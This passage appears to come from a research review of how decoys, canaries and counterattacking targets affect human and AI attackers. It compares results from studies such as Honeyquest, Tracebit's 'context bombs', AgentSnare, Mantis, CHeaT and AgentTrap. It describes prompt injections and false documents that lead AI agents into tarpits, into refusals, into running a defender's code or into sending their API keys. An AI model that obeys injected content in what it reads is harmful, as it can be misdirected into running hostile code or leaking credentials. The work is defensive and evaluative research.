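A questionnaire can isolate how decoys divert attackers better than a day-long attack can. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) showed 12 competitive CTF players and 35 security professionals short pieces of text like those an attacker sees while exploring a system, such as a list of files or a web server's response. Participants could mark any line as something to exploit or as a trap to avoid, in order of preference, or mark nothing. Researchers later used these answers as a baseline for AI models.

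The set contained 174 texts: 80 neutral ones, 23 with a real risk and 71 with a trap. Participants gave 3,669 answers, taking a median of 19 seconds for each. They marked the trap for exploitation in 37% of answers to texts that contained one, and recognised it as a trap in 15%. In texts with a real risk, they marked the risk for exploitation in 44% of answers.

The 37% figure should be compared with a baseline, because participants marked a lot. In 44% of answers to neutral texts, they marked at least one harmless line for exploitation. This figure counts a mark on any line, so it isn't directly comparable with the 37%, but it shows that participants didn't need much temptation to mark something. Some said they thought it better to mark too much than too little. When people marked both a trap and something else, they marked the trap first only 36% of the time.

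A more informative test is whether traps divert people from real weaknesses. Kahlhofer and colleagues took texts with a real weakness, added one of five traps, and compared each person's answers to the two versions. Across 216 pairs, participants marked the real weakness 87 times (40%) without the trap and 68 times (31%) with it, a relative fall of 22%. In 28 pairs the person marked the weakness only when the trap was absent, and in 9 only when it was present.

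People could mark as many lines as they liked, so marking the trap did not stop them from also marking the weakness. The fall therefore suggests that the trap drew attention away from the weakness. But only two of the five traps had a statistically significant effect on their own. The combined test also treats the 216 pairs as independent, although the same people contributed several each, so it probably overstates the certainty. Three participants said that many texts looked alike, which encouraged them to remember the differences, so an added line may have attracted attention partly because it was new.

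### How far the human results apply

The Tularosa participants averaged about four years of experience in network penetration but rated their own expertise in it at only 2.9 out of 5. Over 70% normally worked in teams, and more than half said a typical job lasted a week or longer, but in the study they had one day alone on each network, which probably encouraged them to take risks. Nobody was watching the network, and being noisy had no consequences.

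These conditions probably made detection look easier than it would be against a patient criminal or spy. Other features may have made the decoys look less effective than they could be. Bridges and colleagues cite experts who doubt that simple honeypots will ever convince a skilled person, yet the simple decoys in Tularosa fooled nearly everyone for a day, and more realistic ones might have fooled them for longer.

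Honeyquest gives up even more realism in exchange for control. Participants never ran a command or found out whether a choice had worked, and they knew that some texts contained traps. The results describe first impressions, whereas an attacker with hours to spend could return to a weakness that a trap had hidden at first.

### Predictions for a non-human attacker

Detection should carry over most easily to AI agents because it does not depend on psychology. An agent that scans a whole network will contact the decoys whatever it believes about them. The exception is an agent that knows what triggers the alarms, as the pilot team did after reading the manual.

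For an AI agent, the tokens lost to a decoy should matter more than the minutes, because an agent can repeat a failed exploit far faster than a person, but every failure adds text to its memory and uses up its budget. Irregular found that agents in late 2025 often failed to change course when a route was closed, which suggests that some would persist as the decoys-only group did.

Whether a decoy diverts an AI model may depend on the task. A model that reads every line could list both the trap and the real weakness, so the number of real weaknesses it finds might not fall as it did for people in Honeyquest. An agent that can run only one command at a time still has to choose which one to pursue first.

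Of the effects decoys have on people, doubt is the hardest to predict in a model. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) attributes the success of decoys partly to confirmation bias, in which attackers assume that decoys are real because most things on a network are, even when they see evidence to the contrary. A model could make the same assumption without feeling frustrated or losing confidence. If it learned to hack on passive targets, where nothing is fake, it might make that assumption even more readily than a person. A warning about decoys in its instructions could then change its behaviour more than the vague warning in the Tularosa study changed people's.

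If decoys slowed the Tularosa participants mainly by adding targets, they should also slow an agent that has no human biases, and the same number of real, secure machines should slow it about as much.

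## How decoys affect AI agents

Decoys are used to detect and divert human attackers, and detection carries over to AI agents better than diversion does. In live tests, nearly every attacking agent touches a decoy, but simple decoys have done little to keep agents from their objectives. Newer designs, which respond to the agent or move it to a copy of the target, have cut break-ins to the real target to nearly zero.

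Much of this evidence comes from Horizon3.ai and Tracebit, which both sell security products. Tracebit sells canaries and has called AI attackers an "existential threat" to a company like itself.

### Honeyquest with AI models

Horizon3.ai tested 21 AI models from ten providers on the Honeyquest texts. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises the study, *Honeyquest for LLMs* by Prinos, Brush and Denton. The models made 10,962 decisions on the 174 texts, which works out to three per model for each text. Like the human participants, they could mark lines to exploit and lines to avoid as traps.

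The 21 models marked the trap for exploitation 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest rate of the models, at 61%, while four models, three of them Anthropic's, reached 92%.

The models may have marked more traps than people did because they marked anything promising, rather than because they were more gullible. They also marked more real weaknesses, 77.6% compared with 44% for people. A model that marked anything promising would mark traps and real weaknesses at nearly equal rates, as these models did. People were about 16% less likely to mark a trap than a real weakness, so they may have been slightly better at telling the two apart, but most of the difference between models and people applies to both traps and real weaknesses.

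The models faced no penalty for marking a line, so it was sensible to mark every promising one. The neutral texts can help show whether the traps fooled the models or the models simply marked lines readily. If they marked harmless lines in nearly all of the neutral texts, the 78.5% would be weak evidence about traps in particular.

Traps did not clearly divert the models from real weaknesses. The change for models was 9.9% and not statistically significant, compared with an earlier 22% fall for people. This fits the prediction that a model able to read every line would list both the traps and the real weaknesses.

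#### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

When a model's reasoning mentioned a suspected trap, the model still fell for it 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it only 20% of the time. That is only five points below the overall rate of falling for traps, so suspicion seems to have made little difference. Models that named traps more often were also no better at avoiding them, with a correlation of 0.08. With only 21 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

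The white paper's examples suggest that this gap reflects both failures to recognise traps and deliberate risk-taking. Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two decoy lines, then attacked another line that was also a trap, apparently without suspecting it. Claude Opus 4.7 thought a line might belong to a honeypot but decided it was worth probing anyway, a gamble that could be reasonable for an attacker with little to lose from detection.

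Horizon3.ai's figures for successive models from the same developer suggest that greater capability gives a model some resistance to bait, although the company concludes that it gives none. The rate for Claude Opus fell from 92% in version 4.6 to 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, and OpenAI's fell from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. The lowest rate is still nearly twice the human average, but both developers have since released stronger models.

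The study tested the models' judgement separately from their behaviour. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model received one fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. An agent on a real network has to decide what to try first, learns from the result, and can run out of budget before it gets to everything on its list.

### Canaries in a cloud network

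Tracebit planted canaries in an account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing platform, and had AI agents using ten different models attack it 951 times. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that the agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access, which gives control of the whole account. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a canary alerted the defender first. The median alert came 8 minutes before the agent's first critical action.

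The 14-minute average can only include runs in which the agent became an administrator, and the 95.9% excludes runs that achieved too little to count as a compromise, so neither figure measures how often agents succeeded. In a July follow-up, the five strongest models gained administrator access in 57% of runs without decoys.

The agents' instructions may have made detection easier. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), the report on that follow-up, describes an account with about 300 resources, such as databases and stored passwords, and ten possible attack routes. Agents began with few privileges. Tracebit told them to explore the account fully, do as much as they could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. An agent that explores everything will probably touch a canary. If the 951 earlier runs used similar instructions, their detection rate may overstate how often canaries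 would detect an attacker who wants only one particular database.

The newest results show the same pattern. ARTEX is an open-source framework in which a team of AI agents carries out an attack, and criminals and spies have used it in real intrusions. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of a modified version with six models. The agents touched a canary in every run. The median time to the first touch was between 1.5 and just over 4 minutes for five of the models, and 12 minutes 36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. The account also contained nine extra kinds of trap, so the agents could trigger more decoys than in an ordinary account with a few canaries.

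Ordinary canaries do not seem to obstruct agents much. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested seven models and included comparison runs in which the account contained standard canaries. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of these 71 runs, and in 41 they did so within five minutes. Some objectives, such as reading protected data, were easier than becoming an administrator.

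If canaries barely change how often an agent succeeds, evaluators can add them to an existing cyber range and still compare new scores with old ones. They could then measure how soon a defender could have known about the attack, which they cannot do with a passive target.

### Does warning an agent help the defender?

Tracebit also told some agents that they might face deception. Cox (2026) reports in *Context bombs* that these agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. hrbrmstr sees a conflict between this result and *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in which models suspected traps and attacked them anyway, and notes that Prinos and colleagues called for further work to explain this.

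Both results could be true, because the tests measured different things. All the models in the questionnaire received the same prompt, which asked them to mark traps, so the study had no unwarned group. Tracebit did compare warned agents with unwarned ones, and it reports that the warned agents achieved fewer serious compromises. They could have touched just as many decoys and still achieved less, perhaps because they spent longer checking what they found or gave up early.

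Suspicion also had different consequences in the two tests. A model answering a questionnaire could mark a suspicious line for exploitation without risk. An agent trying to be stealthy had a reason to avoid such a line, but if it mistook a real weakness for a decoy, it lost a way in.

A warning about decoys might help agents avoid them, or it might make agents wary of everything. The red team in the Tularosa pilot reacted in the second way, and AI agents can react similarly. When Tracebit planted a report that falsely described real targets as canaries, four models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Cox had argued that defenders can't exploit the effect of a warning because they don't write the attacker's prompt, but Tracebit's test shows that they can put the warning in the target instead.

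Tularosa's four-group design could show how a warning about decoys affects AI agents. Testers would run the same agents on the same network with and without decoys, and with and without the warning. If warned agents only become better at avoiding decoys, they should touch fewer of them but perform about as well as unwarned agents when there are none. If they become wary of everything, they should achieve less even when every target is real. Testers would also have to count refusals separately, because a warning might make a model decline the task or suspect that it is being tested.

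That experiment would explain Tracebit's result but not why it differs from the questionnaire's. To explain the difference, researchers could give models the Honeyquest texts with and without any mention of traps, then have the same models act on their choices with tools. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) shows that such matched comparisons are practical. It kept the models and workflow the same, changed only the prompt, and found that an agent's knowledge of deception mattered a great deal.

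### What decoys add to hardening

A defender who sets up decoys may also fix real weaknesses at the same time, which makes the effects of the two changes easy to confuse. Ghifiardi (2026) separated them in *Optional Traps* using a mock records service. A debugging page on the service leaked a secret key, and the agent's objective was to use the key to export the records. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions.

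| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Real exports | Agents cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Nothing, as the page was gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with a decoy | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

An agent that used the canary key lost access to the service for 15 minutes. In the one session without a lockout, the agent tried a key the service did not recognise and then ran out of turns.

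The hardened condition is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributed. It showed that closing the leak was enough to stop every export. Without this condition, the fall from 20 exports to none would have looked like a success for deception. The decoy's contribution was to identify 19 attackers whom the hardened service would have turned away without detecting anything unusual.

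However, the experiment could not show that decoys prevent attacks, because the service had only one planted weakness and hardening alone reduced success to zero. On a network with several weaknesses, cutting off an agent when it uses its first canary key might stop it from finding the next real weakness. To measure this effect, a tester would have to leave a real weakness open and compare runs with and without decoys.

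An earlier, exploratory part of the study came close to this comparison. Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the real leak and ran one session with fixed decoys and one with decoys that responded to the agent. In both, the agent ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the records within six requests. In a single session without decoys, the same model found the key but never found the right address for the export. With only one session per condition, the agent's better results with decoys are weak evidence that decoys help an attacker.

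The models were also very small. The 60 main sessions used one with 4 billion parameters and the exploratory sessions used one with 9.7 billion, while Horizon3.ai's questionnaire included models with more than a trillion. The agent in the main study could make only eight requests, and its instructions listed the pages to look at. A stronger agent with more time might test the canary key more carefully, or find a weakness in the service that Ghifiardi had not planted. The rate of 19 in 20 might be lower for a frontier model, and such a model might break into the hardened service. Even for these small models, 0 successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

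Tests on models of any size need a hardened control run, in which the weakness is removed but no decoy is added. If a test removes a weakness and adds a decoy in the same step, the decoy's measured effect will include the effect of removing the weakness.

#### Automatic responses and false alarms

Cox calls Tracebit's eight-minute lead an uncomfortably short time to notice, understand and contain an attack. A response team that needs an hour would often have been in time against the Tularosa participants but usually too late against Tracebit's agents.

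Automatic responses can be much faster. In a separate test on a cloud server, Ghifiardi connected a honeypot's alarm to the service that held the records. When the attacker tried to log in to the honeypot, the service began refusing the attacker's requests within about 0.3 seconds, even though the attacker held a valid key. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single trial, but the delay was so far below eight minutes that it could be hundreds of times longer and still be useful.

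An automatic response also acts on false alarms, and legitimate AI agents may cause more of these than people do. In one of Ghifiardi's multi-agent tests, a legitimate agent had a valid key in its instructions but used the canary key it found instead, and lost access.

An organisation's own AI agents can make decoy alarms less reliable by touching the decoys. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder is on the network on a given day, and a 95% chance that an intruder who is there touches a decoy. If innocent activity touches one on 0.1% of days, there is about a 91% chance that an alarm means an intruder is present. If the organisation's agents raise that rate to 5% of days, the chance falls to 16%. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block.

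### Decoys that respond to the agent

Ghifiardi concluded that a decoy has to be on the attacker's path, because an agent with a working route has no reason to explore anything else. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in fixed decoys and tries to overcome it with a decoy that grows as the agent explores it.

AgentSnare advertises a fake maintenance login beside a real web application. An agent that logs in enters a simulated computer, most of which is generated only as the agent explores it. When the agent opens a file or queries a database, a small language model invents the contents to suit what the agent has been doing. An ordinary program records each invented fact, rejects later inventions that contradict it, and answers repeated requests from the record, so the agent gets the same answer each time it checks a detail.

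To train the small model, the researchers simulated attacks in which a larger model proposed several decoys at each step. They tested each decoy on a simulated attacker and chose the one that best kept the attacker engaged. The training data contained 24,807 of these choices.

The test used 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real, publicly known weaknesses in web applications. Four models attacked each application three times, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. The researchers counted a break-in if any attempt succeeded. They compared AgentSnare with 13 fixed decoys and traps, with Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that gives scripted responses, and with HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to respond. The real weakness in each application stayed reachable throughout.

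| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax M3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 29 of 60 |
| Fixed decoys and traps | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 60 |

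The fixed decoys did not change the number of break-ins. Agents ignored about half of them because those decoys were unrelated to what the agent was trying at the time, and abandoned most of the others after one or two checks. So models that mark nearly every trap in a questionnaire can still abandon a trap quickly once they can test it.

AgentSnare's result is much stronger, although it rests mainly on two of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, which accounted for 24 of the 29 break-ins without a defence. If the 29 cases were independent, zero break-ins among them with AgentSnare would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. An agent instructed to look for deception broke into three applications when they had no defence, and AgentSnare prevented all of its break-ins.

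#### How AgentSnare kept agents away

Wang and colleagues measured the decoy's effect in three ways. If an agent makes T tool calls and first enters the decoy at call τ, then:

- Delay = calls aimed at the decoy ÷ T
- Divert = calls aimed at the decoy after τ ÷ (T − τ)
- Defuse = claims of success based on evidence from the decoy ÷ all valid claims of success

For example, an agent might make 200 calls, enter the decoy at call 40 and aim 90 of its remaining 160 calls at the decoy. Its Delay would be 45.5% (91 of 200) and its Divert would be 56% (90 of 160). AgentSnare's overall scores were 49.9% for Delay, 57.2% for Divert and 89.5% for Defuse.

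The break-ins may have stopped because agents ran out of calls or because they wrongly believed they had succeeded. An agent that spends half of its 200 calls on the decoy has about 100 left for everything else. A control run with no decoy and a limit of 100 calls would show how much the lost calls matter. They probably don't explain the whole drop, since agents spent only 15.6% of their calls on Cowrie, yet break-ins fell by a third.

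False success probably also contributed. Agents facing AgentSnare made 724 claims of success, and 648 of them (89.5%) were based on evidence from the decoy. Agents made about four claims per run, so a few that repeatedly submitted wrong answers may have a large effect on that percentage.

Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSnare with parts removed or replaced, using another model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, as the attacker. MiniMax broke into 6 of the 15 applications when they had no defence, none with the full system, and 3 when AgentSnare's small language model had no special training. When GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose OpenAI model, replaced the small model, MiniMax broke into 1. This rose to 4 when the researchers also removed the program that kept the invented facts consistent. Training and consistency both seem to help, but the difference in each comparison was only three applications.

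### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare protects an application only while the agent prefers the decoy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that does not depend on this preference. Before an attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's source code and predicts where attackers will strike, and another designs decoys based on those predictions. During the attack, an ordinary program examines each request. If a visitor touches a decoy, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted weak points, the program sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

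Roh and colleagues developed the defence on the 40 critical tasks in CVE-Bench, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker. They then tested it against ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, on the same tasks and on 20 new ones.

| Attacker and tasks | Break-ins without the defence | Break-ins with the defence | Exploits that worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 development tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
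| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The 20 new tasks are the fairest test, because the researchers had not used them to design the decoys. On the original 40 tasks, only 31 of ARTEX's runs against the defence were valid. Most of the others were invalid because the agents used a forbidden web tool. None of the invalid runs that the researchers recorded ended in a break-in either.

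ARTEX's exploits often still worked, but on the copy instead of the real application. Across the 60 tasks, it broke into the copy 26 times, whereas without the defence it broke into the real application 35 times. An evaluation that recorded only the real objective would have scored ARTEX at zero and missed most of its ability. Tests with this kind of decoy therefore have to report what happened on the copy as well.

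The decoys may have contributed less than the results suggest. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the program identified the attacker from an attack on a predicted weak point. A decoy exposed the attacker in the other 23. A filter that recognised the same requests and simply blocked the sender might have protected the application just as well. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such a filter, so their study lacks the comparison that Ghifiardi's hardened condition provided.

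The decoys helped when the predictions were wrong. In six valid runs on tasks that ARTEX had solved without the defence, the planning agent failed to predict the real weakness. The program still caught ARTEX each time, because ARTEX touched a decoy or attacked another predicted point first. This protection depends on the attacker trying many things. An attacker that went straight to the real weakness could have succeeded before the program recognised it.

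A copy could have an advantage over a block, because an attacker whose exploit appears to work has no reason to return from another address, as it would if its requests suddenly failed. But the experiment gave each attacker a single connection, so it did not test whether the program could recognise an attacker that had changed its address. An automated visitor that followed links, standing in for normal users, never ended up on the copy in 117 runs, but it did not log in, search or upload files as real users do.

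#### Touching a decoy and believing it

In 30 of 110 valid runs against the defence or an extended version of it, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine. In 20 of those 30, it had no working exploit, so the false finding came entirely from a decoy. In five, the same report correctly identified something else as a decoy, much as Kimi K2.5 had done in the questionnaire.

Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, although it had marked 73% of the traps in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire. The tests differed in several ways. Both attackers were told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, and Opus 4.8 was also asked to note any decoys it saw. But marking a line in the questionnaire meant only that it looked worth attacking, while submitting a secret meant accepting it as the answer. Opus 4.8 may investigate bait readily without readily believing it. If so, canaries would still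 detect models like it after fake evidence had stopped fooling them.

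## Targets that act against the attacking agent

Counterattacking targets are meant to change what an agent does next, which ordinary canaries do little to affect. In published tests, these targets have cut agents' success rates sharply, though much more for some models than for others.

### How a target can influence an agent

In Cybench's notation, a counterattacking target returns an altered observation o′ₜ, so the agent's next memory is mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, o′ₜ). The agent then plans its next action from text that the defender partly wrote. The defender can do this without access to the model, its instructions or the attacker's computer. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that defenders can attack the agent itself.

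Prompt injection works because a model receives both its instructions and the target's output as text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the training is imperfect. Defenders can also mislead an agent with false statements. If a document falsely describes a server as a decoy, an agent may sensibly leave that server alone. Training a model to ignore instructions from its targets would not prevent this, because the document contains no instructions.

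| Aim | Typical method | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Content that makes the model refuse to continue or conclude that there is nothing to attack | Runs that end before the objective |
| Waste its time and money | Searches, slow services or computing work that lead nowhere | Time and cost per objective |
| Misdirect it | False information about which systems are real or worth attacking | Attacks on real and fake systems |
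| Expose it | Requests whose answers reveal that the visitor is a model, or which model it is | Correct identifications and false alarms |
| Reach its operator's machine | Content that leads the agent to run the defender's code or send a credential | Code run or credentials captured |

These aims can conflict. An agent that stops immediately costs its operator almost nothing, and an agent that notices a crude trap may leave before the defender learns anything about the agent.

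### The first experiments

Two research groups published versions of this idea in October 2024, one to find AI attackers and the other to fight them.

To find out how often AI agents were attacking computers on the internet, Reworr and Volkov (2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*) ran a deliberately vulnerable login server at ten internet addresses for about three months. The server's output contained hidden requests that ordinary attack software could not understand but a language model might follow. A person could also follow them, so the researchers measured how quickly each visitor replied. Their own GPT-4o test agents typically replied in less than two seconds.

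The server recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight possible AI agents. In one of these eight cases, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, which suggested that a person was typing. The study could also have missed agents, because one that ignored the requests would have looked like ordinary software. These counts do not show what proportion of attackers were AI agents, since a single attacker can make thousands of attempts.

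Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a defence called Mantis. It places an easily exploited decoy service beside the real one and does nothing until the visitor breaks into the decoy. The break-in gives some assurance that the visitor is hostile, and the researchers found that agents were easier to manipulate once they thought an attack was working. The decoy then returns a prompt injection that either sends the agent into an endless fake file system (a "tarpit") or leads it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine (a "counterstrike").

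The researchers tested three agents, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three very easy CTF machines, running each combination ten times. The agents captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in less than 3% of runs with it. Mantis worked as intended in about 95% of the runs where it was used.

Pasquini and colleagues chose easy machines because an agent that can quickly find the real weakness has less time to fall for the decoy. That makes the result more impressive, but it has two other limitations. A run seems to have ended as soon as either side won, so a successful counterstrike counted as preventing the break-in even though the agent might have gone on to find the flag. The study also had no control run with the same decoys but without the injected text. Such a run would show how much of the effect came from the injection and how much from the decoys being easier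 targets.

Agents never turned back once they were inside the tarpit, but the cost to the attacker depended on the harness. A harness that kept recent output in full reprocessed every long list of fake folders at each step, so it cost much more to run than one that summarised its output.

### Fifteen techniques and eleven machines

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) describes six strategies and 15 techniques that targets can use against an attacking agent. Some hide real assets or make them look unimportant, some reveal that an intruder is a language model, and others stop or slow the agent, for instance by filling its memory with useless leads. Eleven of the 15 techniques rely on misinformation, and only one requires prompt injection. The researchers also released CHeaT, a tool that plants the traps automatically.

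They first tested the techniques one text at a time. They wrote 249 texts and put each in 17 kinds of place, such as file names and configuration files, for 4,233 combinations. The agents PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal read them, and each agent ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the techniques worked between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model.

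For misinformation, however, a trap counted as working as soon as the false information entered the agent's summary of what it knew. An agent could record a false lead and later ignore it, so these rates probably overstate how often the traps would change an attack.

The study is best known for protecting 11 CTF machines with 100% success. Only one agent, PentestGPT with GPT-4o, was tested. It attacked each machine three times with ten planted traps and three times without. The agent never got into a defended machine, but it also failed to get into four of the 11 when they had no defence, so the evidence of protection comes from the other seven. The results support a large effect on this agent, but three attempts per condition are too few for a precise estimate on any one machine.

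All four models date from 2024, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how today's far more capable agents would do.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also gave the agent a prompt that described the traps and told it to avoid them. This cut the traps' success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent also treated 94% of harmless texts as traps. The researchers argue that such an agent would be too suspicious to attack anything. That is plausible, but they measured its suspicion on separate texts rather than over a whole attack, in which an agent could test its suspicions.

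### Triggering a model's own refusals

One of the 15 techniques was to make the model refuse to continue. In July 2026 Tracebit published a test of this approach on much newer models. Tracebit put a short text in a canary in its AWS test account, raising a subject that the model, or the company providing access to it, would refuse to discuss. Agents that read the text often stopped their attack, and the defender still got the canary's alert. Cox calls this a context bomb.

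The study compared accounts with no decoys against accounts with one context bomb, over 152 runs with five models.

| Result | No decoys | One context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack route completed | 91% | 15% |

The context bomb affected Claude Opus 4.8 most, reducing the share of runs in which the model became an administrator from 93% without decoys to zero. It affected Kimi K2.6 least, but the share of that model's runs that completed any attack route still fell from 80% to 22%.

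The baseline contained no canaries, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the canary and the text. The text probably caused most of the effect, because agents in Tracebit's later study nearly always reached an objective despite ordinary canaries.

Texts that made a model refuse when they were the only thing in the prompt mostly failed in the middle of an attack, after the model had read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Cox describes a long search in which Tracebit discarded most of its candidates. The subject of the text also had to suit the model, and what stopped leading Western models differed from what stopped Chinese ones. A defender who doesn't know which model is attacking would therefore need several texts. The difference also lets a defender choose texts that are less likely to stop its own AI agents.

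In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) points out that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit had not tested models with their refusals removed, and it could not test Anthropic's Fable because the model's safeguards blocked the hacking task itself.

This limitation matters even more for capability evaluations, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the attack. Switching off a model's cyber safeguards, as AISI does, might not prevent such refusals. Tracebit had Anthropic's permission to use Opus 4.8 for hacking tests, but the model still stopped because the trap's text concerned a subject other than hacking. An evaluator who used such a trap would be measuring the remaining safeguards, which a criminal with an unrestricted model would not face.

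### Nine traps in a cloud account

Tracebit's October 2026 study tested traps that do not depend on refusals, such as false documents, slow services and apparent attack routes that lead nowhere. The company now calls this whole family of traps "context bombs". It tested nine techniques, separately and all together, on seven models in 773 runs, or about ten for each model in each condition.

Each agent started with few privileges in an AWS account and had two hours. Tracebit counted nine possible objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. The baseline account contained ordinary canaries, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added traps better than the July study did.

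| Result, all seven models | Ordinary canaries only | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reaching at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs reaching one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Objectives completed per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The cost per objective rose about 23-fold, mostly because agents completed fewer objectives. The cost per run rose only 1.6- to 3.9-fold, depending on the model. Even $31 would not deter many criminals, and Tracebit itself argues that keeping attackers from their objectives matters more than wasting their money.

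#### Models that looked alike

The traps affected some models much more than others. Without traps, the seven models together failed in only one run. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 and GLM 5.3 in 2. Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber did not reach an objective in any of their 40 runs.

The baseline test was saturated, so it could not distinguish between the models, but success rates on the test with traps ranged from 0% to 80%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a counterattacking target can expose differences between models that are not visible with a more passive one. Astra's lead over the four models that scored zero is too large to be chance. The order of the other models is less certain, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 30%.

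The differences could mean that Astra is better at hacking, better at checking claims, or just more persistent. Persistence may be part of the explanation, since its average run lasted 81 minutes with the traps and 9 without. The traps still hurt Astra's performance. It completed 1.1 objectives per run with them, compared with 2.4 without.

For the four weakest models, most of the effect may have come from one trap. The false report describing real targets as canaries had by itself cut their successes almost to zero, so the other eight traps could add little. These agents could exploit the weaknesses but were persuaded not to try. An evaluator who saw only the final score might wrongly conclude that they lacked the skill. An attacker who told them to ignore such reports might get a very different result.

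Some traps delayed an agent without stopping it. One drew agents into working through encrypted material. GLM 5.3 reached an objective in all ten of its runs with this trap, as it had in its runs without the trap, but its average time to the first objective rose from 4 minutes to 31. That delay could help a defender who gets an early alert and responds within half an hour, but the attack still succeeds if nobody responds.

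The two-hour limit makes it harder to tell whether the traps in the combined test prevented attacks or only delayed them. Some agents that failed might have succeeded with more time, especially if the traps' delays added up. Rerunning the test with a longer limit would show how many attacks the traps had only delayed.

#### Why refusals need separate treatment

Tracebit excluded refusals, blocks by AI providers and technical failures from the October results. Suppose an agent reaches an objective in 90% of the runs it doesn't refuse, with or without traps, but the traps make it refuse half the time. Its success rate would appear to fall from 90% to 45% if testers counted refusals as successful defences, but would stay at 90% if they excluded them.

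Both figures could be useful, since the 45% describes an attacker who uses the model with its safeguards on and the 90% describes one who has removed them. A capability evaluation needs the 90% figure, so Tracebit's choice was sensible. In the July study, refusals were the effect the company wanted to measure, so excluding them would have made no sense.

Excluding runs in which the agent refuses can also introduce bias. If the traps mostly cause refusals in runs where the agent is doing well, the remaining runs will make the traps look more effective than they are. The safest approach is to report the number of refusals in each condition alongside the success rate.

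Tracebit is adding the techniques to its product and describes itself as "naturally biased". The result is more credible than a typical vendor's figure because the study included a baseline and excluded refusals, but no independent group has repeated the study in another network.

### Exposing the agent and its operator

A target can also try to find out who or what is attacking. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a honeypot designed to obtain the attacker's API key, the credential that an agent uses to pay for access to its model. The honeypot answers cautiously at first and monitors whether the agent keeps pursuing the false lead. If the agent does, the honeypot requests the key as though the attack required it.

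The researchers tested eight publicly available agents, each with two models, on a web application that also had a real weakness. They ran each combination three times per condition, for 48 runs in each. AgentTrap reduced the number of runs with a successful attack on the real weakness from 46 to 38, and it captured a key in nine runs.

All nine keys came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which also accounted for six of the eight attacks prevented. Both ran on DeepSeek models. They sent their keys in all six runs with the smaller model and in three of six with the larger one. CAI's instructions included checking the target's responses for malicious content, but it still sent its key in five of six runs.

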